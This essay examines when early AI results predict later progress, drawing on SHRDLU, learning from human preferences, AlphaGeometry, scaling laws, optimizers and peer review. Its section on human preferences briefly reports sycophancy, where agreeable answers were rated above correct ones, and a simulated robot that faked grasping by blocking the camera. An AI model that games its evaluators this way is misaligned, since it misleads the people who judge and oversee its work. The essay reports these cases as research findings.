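Minsky and Papert, who headed Winograd's laboratory, were confident that his approach would extend to other domains. In *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973* (1973), they called SHRDLU a clear breakthrough and planned to move from blocks to electronics. A computer with a camera and a mechanical hand would look at an unfamiliar circuit board, be told that one of the diodes was probably defective, and check and replace it. They wrote that they would be surprised if any of their milestones took as much as three years. They were confident partly because they thought intelligence had a large number of parts, but fewer than an Apollo mission, and that their laboratory had already considered a significant fraction of them.

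The mathematician James Lighthill reached the opposite conclusion in *Part I Artificial Intelligence*, a report for Britain's Science Research Council. He admired Winograd's thesis enough to add a postscript about it, and thought it contributed mainly to the study of how people use language. But he noted that a large computer and very sophisticated programming had been barely enough for slow conversation about a table top. He wrote that extending this to wider subjects would be "opposed violently by the combinatorial explosion", his term for the growth in the number of ways to group facts as a program's knowledge increases.

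Lighthill was right about SHRDLU. The approach did not extend to ordinary conversation, and Winograd later turned to other work. The LessWrong post *SHRDLU, understanding, anthropomorphisation and hindsight bias* argues that his colleagues' confidence in the approach was wrong but not unreasonable. They knew how simple the program was, so its performance suggested to them that understanding language must be fairly simple too. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, read the early predictions and their critics and guessed that Dreyfus would have persuaded him at the time, but he couldn't be confident of it.

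The post probably captures how the demonstration felt, but it underrates what had already been published. Winograd himself warned in 1973 that a program can succeed because its author has carefully chosen a problem that some special trick will solve, and he gave two earlier programs, ELIZA and STUDENT, as impressive examples. Methods that worked only on narrow problems had therefore already produced striking conversations, so another one should have counted for less as evidence.

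He also described a difficulty that did not arise with the blocks. Suppose someone says, "I dropped a bottle of Coke on the table and it broke." The table probably broke if the speaker has just asked for the tool box, and the bottle if the speaker has asked for furniture polish. A listener can tell only by knowing what people do with tools and polish and by guessing what the speaker wants. Winograd admitted that his program had almost none of this knowledge. Even within the blocks world, the program answered that it did not know whether one pyramid could support another, because there was no example on the table. It could settle the question only by trying to stack two and failing.

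Winograd later said that he had worked through SHRDLU's published dialogue line by line, and that a question from outside it had only some probability of getting an answer. Anyone with access to the program could have discovered this in an afternoon by asking such questions, and according to Minsky and Papert it was available over the ARPA network, a forerunner of the internet. They reported that several groups were connecting SHRDLU to other programs, but conceded that these uses did not go beyond what it could already do.

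Lighthill's success is not a reason to trust sceptics too much. In the same report he wrote that recognising handwritten characters appeared "completely out of reach", and that the large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech had been wholly wasted. By the late 1990s banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques. He correctly identified an obstacle that stopped many programs of his time, but he could not tell which tasks would have a way round it.

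### Learning from human preferences

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and for many tasks nobody can write one down. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) let people supply it by comparison. A person watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each a second or two long, and chose the better one. A neural network called a reward predictor learned to give every moment of behaviour a score. If R₁ and R₂ are the total scores of the two clips, the researchers assumed that

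P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

and adjusted the predictor to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Meanwhile the agent learned to earn the predicted reward, which produced new clips for people to compare.

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. The results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. In the best-known demonstration, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour.

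Two years later Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tried the method on a language model in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. It worked well for adjusting the style of a text, but the summaries were disappointing because after 60,000 comparisons the model mostly copied whole sentences from the original. By 2022 the method worked much better. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion adjustable numbers, to those of the 175-billion version of GPT-3. OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year, and learning from human preferences became a standard stage in training language models.

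A careful reader in 2017 had good reason to expect the method to apply widely, because nothing in its formula depends on robots or games. It needs pairs of outputs that a person can compare and a model that can learn from rewards, and people can compare two paragraphs about as easily as two backflips. But the reader could not have learned from the paper that language models would soon write well enough to make such training worthwhile. Without those models, the method would have applied just as widely in principle but had far fewer uses.

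The premise about difficulty was only partly true. People can judge a backflip at a glance, but not a long medical answer. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that people, and reward predictors trained on their choices, sometimes rated a well-written answer that agreed with the user above a correct one. There had been a hint of this in the narrow domain, where OpenAI's 2017 announcement described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. AI companies adopted the method anyway, because an imperfect way of training on people's judgements was still far more useful than none.

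### From competition geometry to open problems

In January 2024, Trinh, Wu and colleagues at Google DeepMind and New York University presented AlphaGeometry in *Solving Olympiad Geometry without Human Demonstrations*. The system solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads, a contest for the world's best school students. A program with hand-written rules first deduced everything it could from the diagram. If that did not solve the problem, a language model suggested an extra point or line, and the program ran again. The researchers had trained the language model on 100 million computer-generated theorems.

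There were good reasons for caution. The system's notation could express only about three-quarters of Olympiad geometry problems, and nothing from number theory or algebra. Its lead was also smaller than it looked. The original comparison credited Wu's method, an algebraic technique from the 1970s, with solving 10 of the 30 problems. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) solved 15 with it, and 21 when they combined it with deduction rules, without using a language model.

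Geometry problems of this kind share one important difficulty with mathematics in general. To find a helpful extra line, a solver has to think of something that is not in the question, and there are infinitely many lines to choose from. But these problems also come with a small vocabulary, a statement to prove and the assurance that a short proof exists, and research mathematicians often have none of these. In January 2024, this result alone was not enough evidence to predict that AI would soon settle famous conjectures.

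In under three years, AI went from solving problems in one branch of a school competition to solving central problems in a research field. In July 2024 a new version of AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof, a system that writes proofs in the checking language Lean, solved four of the six problems in that year's Olympiad. A year later language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of six within the contest's time limit, with proofs in ordinary English. The refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis followed in October 2026, as did OpenAI's release of manuscripts on hundreds of open problems, including a proof of the unique games conjecture.

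As in video description, the task was a better guide to later progress than the method. These results came mainly from general language models, and none came from adding more geometry rules. Proofs were still checked mechanically.

A 2023 essay, *The AI Progress Paradox*, shows how the first-step argument can mislead in the other direction. Language models were then passing one examination after another, and the essay compared them to a tennis player who wins every major tournament but whom nobody would expect to win the Tour de France next. It warned against assuming that the models would soon manage large-scale, open-ended creative work, and expected human-level AI to take decades. Yet within three years language models were producing original mathematics. Much the same reasoning had been correct about SHRDLU, and only facts about the particular systems could have distinguished the two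 cases.

### Looking for a warning sign

One possible sign that a result won't carry over is hand-coded knowledge. Programmers had to write in what SHRDLU knew about blocks, and the 2012 video system needed hand-written sentence templates, so each new subject would have required more of this work. The reward predictor and the later language models learned from examples instead. But hand-coding did not stop the expert systems of the 1980s, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists, from spreading through industry. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, a system that configured computer orders was saving its owner an estimated $40 million a year by 1986, and the chemical company DuPont soon had 100 expert systems in use. They carried over from one narrow domain to another because companies were willing to pay for new rules each time. Hand-coding therefore indicates how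 much work each extension will take, which may be acceptable for a hundred business tasks but hopeless for the whole of English.

A result may fail to carry over even when the program learned from experience. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro's program TD-Gammon learned backgammon by playing against itself. Its first version had no built-in knowledge of strategy and played about as well as the best earlier program. Researchers who tried similar methods on chess and Go got much weaker results for years. One probable reason is that the dice in backgammon force a learner into many different positions, and chess has no dice.

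TD-Gammon also counts against a second candidate, performance that improves with more data. It got better with more games, but only at backgammon. AlphaGeometry solved 21 problems when the researchers used a fifth of its training data and 25 when they used all of it, but this is weak evidence about how the method would do in number theory, because all the data was geometry. Improvement with more data is better evidence when the additional data comes from the wider domain, as it did when people began comparing summaries instead of robots. Even then, the method may take a long time to work across that domain. Lighthill knew of speech recognisers that improved with data from more speakers, and thought them feasible only for very small vocabularies such as the ten digits. Learning from recordings did become the way to recognise ordinary speech, but it took decades.

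A method may not carry over to other domains even if its definition, like that of the preference formula, makes no reference to a domain. Researchers in the 1960s wrote many "general" problem-solving programs, meant to work on anything that could be put into the right form, but Lighthill reported that their performance on actual problems had always been disappointing.

A machine's ability to check the answers is not a reliable sign that a result will carry over, although mathematics suggests it might be. Chess has equally clear outcomes, but chess programs became very strong through methods that had little to do with the rest of thinking. According to a history quoted by Muehlhauser, some founders of AI were convinced that whoever got to the essence of great chess would have got to the core of human intellect. That belief, the purest form of the premise about difficulty, was false. Preference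 learning did carry over, even though its only standard was somebody's opinion, which no machine could check.

Each of these features probably affects the odds that a result carries over, but none separates the results that do from those that don't. Success in a second domain seems more informative. SHRDLU's approach did not extend to one. Christiano and colleagues used the same method on robots and video games in their first paper, and AI mathematics went from geometry to the rest of the Olympiad in six months.

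Self-driving cars fit this rule poorly. Several vehicles completed a race through mock city streets in 2007, and by 2023 driverless cars had covered millions of miles on public roads, yet *The AI Progress Paradox* still described them as not ready for general use. The essay explains that some difficulties appear only after others have been solved. A car that cannot stay in its lane never gets far enough to meet a fire hose across the road, and apparently nobody foresaw that people would put traffic cones on the bonnets to confuse the software. In such a domain, researchers cannot list the remaining difficulties beforehand, so even several successful steps are weak evidence of how many are left.

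### Rankings carry over better than scores

Until the 1980s, AI researchers mostly judged one another's work by slow, informal means such as peer review. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, describe how American government funders then pushed the field towards benchmarks, which gave a quick and clear signal but measured little besides accuracy. A benchmark is a narrow domain, and researchers have since measured how far success on one carries over to other data, at least in image classification.

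For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two famous benchmarks, following the original procedures as closely as they could. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in a thousand categories, existing models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images than on the old. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, they scored 3 to 15 points lower. But the order of the models hardly changed, and a one-point lead on an old test corresponded to a lead of more than one point on the new one. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) later traced most of the drop on ImageNet to a statistical bias in how the new images were selected.

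That experiment used already-trained models and pictures meant to match the old ones. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) went much further in *ImageNot*. They collected a dataset the same size as ImageNet, but with different categories and noisy web images, and trained the main network designs of the ImageNet period on it from scratch, including AlexNet. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

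Moritz Hardt discusses these results in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. For years engineers tried out designs on CIFAR-10, which has tiny pictures in ten categories, before moving to ImageNet, which has photographs in a thousand. The rankings of designs on the two datasets mostly agreed, despite how little CIFAR-10 contains. Scores do not transfer, even between similar datasets, and Hardt concludes that the ranking of models is a benchmark's main scientific product. So someone who saw one design clearly beat another on CIFAR-10 had a decent reason to expect it to win on ImageNet, without knowing how accurate either design would be there.

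If a program keeps its rank in another domain, that is evidence of how it compares with other programs there, not of how well it works. Around 1972 SHRDLU may well have been the best program for conversation about blocks, and it might also have come first in a contest of conversation about the news, even if it got almost every answer wrong. Its rank would not help a funder who needs a program that works.

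The evidence also comes from fairly similar tasks, and from designs that varied a good deal in quality. When two methods are a fraction of a point apart, sampling error alone can reverse their order. In *Does Progress on ImageNet Transfer to Real-World Datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) took networks whose ImageNet accuracy ranged from 57% to 83% and tested them on six practical problems, such as identifying animals in wildlife camera pictures. On several of these problems, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy did not consistently do better.

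Language models present new problems. Their benchmarks often combine many tasks into one ranking, and Hardt's essay points out that adding weak models to such a benchmark can change the order at the top. Suppose model A beats model B on three of five tasks, and the benchmark ranks models by their average place. A comes first, with an average of 1.4 against 1.6. Now add a weak model C, which comes last on those three tasks but between B and A on the other two. A's average becomes 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B is now first, although neither model has changed.

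The language models were also trained on different parts of the internet, and one model's training data may include far more material that resembles the test. In the ImageNet period everyone trained on the same pictures, so a better score was likely to mean a better design. To restore something like that condition, Hardt proposes training each language model on the same examples of a task before testing it.

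## Ad hoc techniques: whether a trick will last at larger scale

A method can outperform alternatives in fair comparisons, work on related tasks and still disappear within a few years, because it only fixed a weakness in the networks used at the time. Many AI systems contain a dozen small adjustments that someone tried and kept because the score went up. Sceptics call such adjustments ad hoc and expect little to come of a result that depends on them.

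### What "ad hoc" means

"Ad hoc" is Latin for "for this", and philosophers use it for changes that only rescue a theory from one difficulty. Popper condemned scientists who saved a refuted theory in this way. *Moving Too Fast* (Scott, 2011) gives a seventeenth-century example. When experimenters stood a tube of mercury in a pool of mercury, a space appeared at the top of the tube. Franciscus Linus, who believed that nature contains no vacuum, proposed that an invisible material filled the space and held the mercury up.

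Lakatos defined "ad hoc" more precisely. On his account, a change to a theory is ad hoc if the new version predicts nothing that the old one did not, or if none of its new predictions has come true. He also used the term for patches that disregarded the research programme's plan, even if they succeeded. But he was more tolerant than Popper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought it could be rational to put an inconsistency into a "temporary, ad hoc quarantine" and carry on, as Bohr did with his model of the atom.

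Scott argues that a scientist's motive is irrelevant to whether a hypothesis is ad hoc. Max Planck introduced his constant h simply to make the theory of heat radiation fit at all wavelengths, and Einstein later vindicated it. Scott calls a hypothesis ad hoc if contrary evidence leads scientists to accept it even though it does not follow from that evidence together with the theory's core and other assumptions. Planck's hypothesis is not ad hoc by this definition, because no other value of h would have worked. The definition is too strict for AI. Hardly any design decision in a neural network follows from theory, so nearly all of them, including the best, would count as ad hoc.

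Lakatos's version is easier to adapt. A technique is ad hoc if researchers added it to fix one failure and it improves nothing else. People can start testing for this right away by trying the technique on other networks and other data.

Critics often use "ad hoc" for two different faults. A technique is unexplained if nobody knows why it works, and it is specific to one task if it makes sense only there. The sentence templates of the 2012 video system were specific to one task but easy to explain. As *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains, unexplained techniques are common in AI because researchers can train a system directly on the measure they use to judge it, so performance can keep improving without a mature theory.

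### AlexNet

AlexNet, the image classifier that won a major contest in 2012, looked like a collection of tricks. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes them. The network had 60 million parameters, or adjustable numbers, and the researchers split it across two graphics processors because it did not fit on one. They enlarged the training set with shifted, mirrored and recoloured copies of the pictures. During training, dropout randomly switched off half of the neurons in some layers so that the network could not rely on any particular one. Each neuron passed on positive inputs and replaced negative ones with zero. Local response normalisation reduced a neuron's output when its neighbours were strongly active.

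People saw the importance of AlexNet's result in the 2012 image-recognition contest within months. The entry, an average of several networks, missed the correct label in its five best guesses for 15.3% of the test pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Sampling error could not plausibly explain such a lead. In March 2013, about five months after the results, Google bought the small company that AlexNet's three makers had founded, and most of the leading entries in that year's contest were networks of the same general type.

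Of these tricks, the simple neuron response and the altered copies of pictures became standard, and dropout remained common for years, but local response normalisation soon disappeared. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, found that it did not improve their deeper networks and used more memory and time.

In 2012, testing a trick on a second dataset would not have been enough to tell whether it would last. The AlexNet paper also tested local response normalisation on the small pictures of CIFAR-10, where it cut the error from 13% to 11%, but the gains on the two datasets did not carry over to a different network design. The simple neuron response (ReLU) had a better record, since other researchers had already used it in other kinds of network. It also made training several times faster, which becomes more valuable as networks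 grow.

The core of AlexNet was not ad hoc, because it used a convolutional network, a design from the 1980s that looks for the same small patterns everywhere in a picture. The researchers also made the kind of prediction Lakatos valued, that their results would improve with faster processors and bigger datasets alone. This general approach lasted, though later researchers replaced much of the original recipe. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that reaching AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012.

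### Batch normalisation

In 2015 Ioffe and Szegedy introduced a technique that was plainly useful and poorly understood, in *Batch Normalization*. Networks train on small batches of examples. For each neuron, the technique takes the inputs x that arrive during one batch, subtracts their mean μ and divides by their standard deviation σ:

y = γ × (x − μ) / σ + β

In batch normalisation, the network learns a scale γ and a shift β, so it can undo the normalisation if that helps. With this technique and some other adjustments, an image classifier reached its earlier accuracy in one-fourteenth of the training steps. Other groups could check the gain on their own networks within days, and within a year or so most new image classifiers used the technique.

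Ioffe and Szegedy attributed the gain to a reduction in "internal covariate shift". As the early layers of a network learn, the inputs to the later layers keep changing, and normalising them was supposed to give the later layers a steadier target. *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2018) tested this by adding random noise after the normalisation. The noise's mean and spread changed at every step, so the later layers had a less steady target than in an ordinary network. The networks still trained about as well as they did without the noise. The paper proposed instead that the technique makes the error change more smoothly as the parameters change, so training can safely take larger steps.

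Batch normalisation was a real gain, though its explanatory value was doubtful. It was not ad hoc, since it helped on many networks and tasks. Anyone could see its limits from the formula without settling the dispute over why it worked. A mean and standard deviation from two examples are very noisy, and the technique does work badly with tiny batches. Language models mostly use a related method that averages within each example. The technique was also never strictly necessary, since in 2021 Brock, De and colleagues trained highly accurate image classifiers without any normalisation step (*High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization*).

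### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that methods that can use ever more computation win in the long run. He knew of two such methods, search and learning. He observed that researchers keep building their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This is satisfying and helps at first, but then progress stalls, and a simpler method with more compute overtakes it. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

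Sutton's rule fits several past cases. It would have counted against SHRDLU's hand-written knowledge and video templates, and in favour of AlexNet. But Sutton drew it from cases whose outcomes he already knew, and it doesn't predict when a method will succeed. Someone who had applied it to speech recognition in the 1970s would have been right about the direction but might have waited decades for a product.

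The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that human knowledge had only moved into the design of the networks. For example, people built into convolutional networks the fact that a cat is still a cat in another corner of the picture, rather than leaving the networks to learn it. Later work partly supports both men. In *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues classified images with a network that had almost none of this built-in knowledge. It did worse than convolutional networks when trained on about a million pictures, but better when trained on 300 million.

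The machine-learning researcher Max Welling made a related objection in 2019. He argued that learning from data alone works well when data is plentiful, but that many problems have little data, and a model of how the world works has to make up for the shortage.

A more practical weakness is that the rule doesn't help researchers choose between two methods that both learn and both use more compute. Most current disputes in AI are about such choices, and to settle them, researchers have to measure how each method improves.

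### What an ablation can reveal

Researchers usually begin with an ablation, removing one component at a time. This can show that a trick does nothing. But it only measures what a component contributes to one system at one size, with all the other components present, and people often draw broader conclusions from it.

If two components do the same job, removing either one does no harm, because the other takes over. A researcher may conclude that both are useless, even though removing both could ruin the system. The opposite mistake is to count overlapping gains more than once. Gundlach and colleagues measured several well-known improvements to language models one at a time. Multiplied together, the separate gains implied a 21.7-fold saving in compute, but the improvements saved only a factor of 7.9 when combined.

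An ablation can also mislead if the remaining system needs new settings. A network without its normalisation step may fail only because the training steps are now too large for it. And no ablation can explain why a component helps. Removing batch normalisation would have shown that it mattered, but Santurkar and colleagues had to leave it in place and disrupt its supposed mechanism to test why.

The main limitation of an ablation here is that it measures a trick's value only at the network size tested. A trick that helps a small network may help more, less or not at all on one a thousand times larger. Researchers therefore have to repeat the comparison at several sizes and look for a trend.

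### Scaling laws and late overtaking

A scaling law describes such a trend. It is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data or compute. For language models the error is usually the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. In the simplest form,

error = a × C^(−γ)

where C is the compute. The constant a sets the error at the starting point, and the exponent γ sets how fast it falls. If a trick lowers only the constant, it saves the same proportion of compute at every size. A trick that raises the exponent becomes more valuable as C grows, and it may look bad at first.

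Suppose method A has error 3.0 × C^(−0.05) and method B has error 3.3 × C^(−0.06), where C is measured in units of the smallest experiment.

| Compute C | Error of A | Error of B | B compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.30 | 10.0% worse |
| 10 | 2.67 | 2.87 | 7.5% worse |
| 100 | 2.38 | 2.50 | 5.0% worse |
| 1,000 | 2.12 | 2.18 | 2.7% worse |
| 10,000 | 1.893 | 1.899 | 0.3% worse |
| 1,000,000 | 1.50 | 1.44 | 4.2% better |

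B loses every test up to 10,000 times the original compute. The ratio of its error to A's is 1.1 × C^(−0.01), which equals 1 when

C = 1.1^100 ≈ 13,800

A researcher who ran only the smallest test would drop B. One who ran the first two would see A's lead narrow from 10% to 7.5%, and could work out that B should overtake near 14,000 units. B's eventual 4.2% advantage is worth having. Errors fall slowly as compute grows, so A would need about 2.4 times as much compute to match B at a million units.

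A small measurement error can change this forecast greatly. Suppose the first measurement is exact, but noise makes the gap at C = 10 look like 8.5% instead of 7.5%. The predicted crossing moves to about 9 million. If the gap looks like 6.5%, the crossing moves to about 900. Spacing the experiments further apart narrows this range. With tests at C = 1 and C = 100, the same one-point error in the second measurement gives a range from about 2,700 to 160,000, which is still wide but good enough for some decisions.

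A floor on the error can do more damage than noise. Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can bring its loss down to zero, and a realistic scaling law has an added constant E:

error = E + a × C^(−γ)

Suppose that A's true error is 2 + 1.0 × C^(−0.176) and B's is 2 + 1.3 × C^(−0.176). At C = 1 and C = 10, these formulas give the same errors as the first two rows of the table, to within 0.01. The gap again narrows from 10% to 7.5%, but this time B never overtakes A, because both errors approach the same floor of 2 and the part of B's error above it stays 30% larger than A's. Experiments at C = 1 and C = 10 therefore cannot show whether B will overtake A. A third at C = 100 might, since A's error would be 2.44 with the floor and 2.38 without it.

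*Coupled Scaling* (2026) reviews cases in which the scaling trend breaks or the ranking of network designs changes as they grow. According to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), researchers still lack a theory that predicts how the exponents and constants of scaling curves change with the details of training.

### Gains that grow with size

Gundlach and colleagues looked for such effects in the history of language models. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale, even after combining its own experiments with estimates from other research. Most individual improvements made training less than twice as efficient.

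They found much of the remainder in the change from LSTMs, recurrent networks that read text one word at a time, to Transformers, the design behind today's language models. They trained both at several sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and subtracted an estimated floor from the losses. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. Extending the trend to the compute of a leading model in 2023 implies a factor of 352 for an early form of the Transformer. This extrapolates very far from small networks, and it depends heavily on the scaling exponent for LSTMs, which few people have tried to scale well.

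Gundlach and colleagues conclude that important methods may look modest in small experiments, and that some may even do worse there. The Transformer's advantage was partly visible from the start. When Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced it in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), it beat the best translation systems of the time and took less computation to train. Researchers could see that it was better, but they could not see how much its lead would grow.

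*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme version, in which better algorithms raise a system's abilities only if there is enough compute to use them. Under that assumption, a small laboratory could have the better method and no way of finding out that it is better.

Until recently, most researchers thought that changes to a network's design affected only the constant in a scaling law, not the exponent. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, report an exception. They started training with a shallow network and made it deeper partway through. Compared with a standard Transformer, this saved a factor of 1.55 in compute at 10^20 calculations, and the fitted curves implied that the saving would grow. To test this, they trained a model with eight times the largest compute used in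 the fit. Its loss matched the prediction, and the saving was a factor of 1.8. Their forecast of a factor of 2.7 at 10^25 calculations deserves less trust, because it extrapolates to about 8,000 times the compute of that test.

*Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) describes a case close to the imaginary one of A and B. A training method called ADANA starts behind two rivals, Muon and SOAP, but its error falls faster as training runs get longer. On the longest runs, it catches up with Muon and becomes competitive with SOAP.

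### Optimizers under fair tuning

Muon and SOAP are optimizers, rules for changing a network's parameters after each batch of examples. AdamW has been the standard optimizer for language models for years. Researchers have proposed many replacements, and often claim that these train a model in half the time.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall et al., 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternative optimizers, each tuned separately, on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Much of the alternatives' claimed advantage came from comparisons with a poorly tuned AdamW. Adjusting only AdamW's learning rate (the size of its steps) made training up to twice as fast in a recipe that many earlier papers had copied. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW.

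Even this lead shrank as models grew. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon was only about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW, and it no longer did better on ten benchmarks, averaging 66.98 against AdamW's 67.15. A scaling law fitted to the results predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues also found that the ranking of two optimizers could reverse late in a training run, as the learning rate fell, so stopping early could make the worse one look better.

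By September 2025, Muon looked like a trick for small models. Three months later, *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) offered another explanation. The best learning rate and weight decay (a setting that steadily shrinks the parameters) for a small network are usually wrong for a large one, and large models are too expensive to tune by trial and error. Qiu and colleagues derived rules for adjusting the learning rate to the size of the network and combined them with a simple rule for weight decay. With these rules, Muon and two similar optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, though the advantage quickly vanished when the wrong rules were used.

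They also point out that such estimates are sensitive to small differences in loss. If loss falls as a power of compute with an exponent of 0.05, a small relative change in loss corresponds to a relative change in compute about 1/0.05 = 20 times as large. A 2% difference in loss, which slightly poor settings could easily cause, therefore looks like a 40% difference in compute.

Several of the sceptics then found their own remedy. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) replaced weight decay with a rule that holds constant the overall size of each block of parameters and of each change to it. At 1.2 billion parameters, AdamW would have needed 1.2 to 1.3 times as much training text to match Muon with this rule, and about 1.1 times as much to match ordinary Muon. In one comparison at 8 billion parameters, the modified Muon finished with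 a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's, but the researchers had chosen the settings for both runs by hand, so this is weaker evidence than the smaller tests.

The 2025 forecast was reasonable for Muon as people then used it, but its shrinking lead turned out to reflect the settings as much as the method. Uptake would not have shown whether the lead lasts at larger scale either. The Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, using a variant of Muon. This proves that the method can work at that size, but not that it works better than AdamW, because nobody trained a second Kimi K2 with AdamW for comparison.

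### Choosing training data with small models

Measuring how often small experiments correctly predict which of two options will work better at large scale requires large-scale results for many pairs of options. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) provides these for training data. It covers 1,050 models trained on 25 collections of text, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random starting points for each combination of collection and size.

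When the collections were ranked by the results of 150-million-parameter models, the ranking correctly predicted the better collection for a 1-billion-parameter model in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Each small model used roughly 2% of the compute of a large one. Of the 300 possible pairs, about 60 would still be predicted wrongly, and errors were presumably more common where the two collections were nearly equal.

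Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting a curve to results at several sizes and extending it. None beat the simple ranking for the same compute, although the example of A and B suggests that extending a curve should work better. The curves seemed to cross fairly often, but the researchers could not easily tell true crossings from noise. Even at the largest size, scores on a typical benchmark could vary between repeated runs on the same text with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points.

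Choosing a better measure of performance improved predictions more than fitting a better curve. A small model gets most hard questions wrong, so its score hardly changes when its training data improves. But the probability it gives to the correct answer can rise long before that answer becomes its first choice. With measures based on this probability, small runs predicted the winner more than 80% of the time on several benchmarks, using 0.01% of the large model's compute. Predictions for two programming tests went from little better than chance to about 80% correct, while those for two mathematics tests stayed close to chance. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) looks for more such measures on the same collection of models, because benchmark scores at small scale are noisy or no better than guessing.

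Training settings can also make small-scale comparisons misleading. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a small model on two versions of the same dataset, one of which had fewer repeated documents. One version gave better results at a common learning rate, and the other did at a slightly higher rate. Data teams usually use the same settings for every dataset they compare, but the team that trains the final model will tune the settings to the chosen data.

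The remedy was to train the small models with a learning rate far below normal. This makes the models worse but improves the comparison between datasets. With very small steps, a model's performance depends mostly on whether the dataset pushes it in a direction that reduces its error on the test text. Larger steps add effects that depend on the training settings. Across 23 datasets, the rankings from a 125-million-parameter model trained this way had a correlation above 0.95 with those from carefully tuned 1-billion-parameter models. The result is impressive, though 1 billion parameters is small by current standards.

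The ranking of some choices changes with a much smaller increase in scale. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) reports experiments on how many times to repeat a limited stock of text. With 35 million parameters, 36 repetitions of text derived from Wikipedia gave a lower loss than 24, but with 80 million parameters, 24 was clearly better. Larger models tend to memorise repeated text more readily. A researcher who knew this could have guessed that the best number of repetitions would fall as the model grew, but would still have needed the larger runs to find out how far.

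## How well reviewers, authors and models pick out important papers

Usually a handful of people read a new paper and decide whether it matters, without testing its method at several sizes or running any other new experiment. Researchers have recorded many of these judgements and compared them with what happened to the papers afterwards.

### Two committees for the same papers

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, returned to an experiment that they had run as programme chairs of NeurIPS 2014. They had sent about a tenth of that year's 1,678 submissions to two committees that worked independently. For the 166 papers that completed the process, the decisions were:

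| | Second committee accepted | Second committee rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 22 | 21 |
| First committee rejected | 22 | 101 |

Each committee accepted only about half of the papers that the other chose, which alarmed many people in the field. Their decisions still agreed much more than random decisions would have. The second committee accepted 51% of the papers that the first accepted and 18% of those it rejected. The figure of one half is uncertain because each committee accepted fewer than 50 papers. Cortes and Lawrence put the plausible range at roughly 38% to 64%.

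To find out where the disagreement came from, they split each score into the quality that all of a paper's reviewers saw, the reviewer's general leniency, and an opinion that only that reviewer held. After they corrected for leniency, private opinion made up half of the variation. Averaging should cancel much of it. With variances of 1.28 for shared quality and 1.27 for private opinion, the average scores of two groups of k reviewers should have a correlation of

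1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/k)

where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. This gives 0.50 for single reviewers and 0.75 for groups of three. The two committees' averages actually correlated at 0.55. One possible reason is that reviewers on the same committee influenced one another when they discussed a paper, so that three reviewers supplied fewer than three independent opinions.

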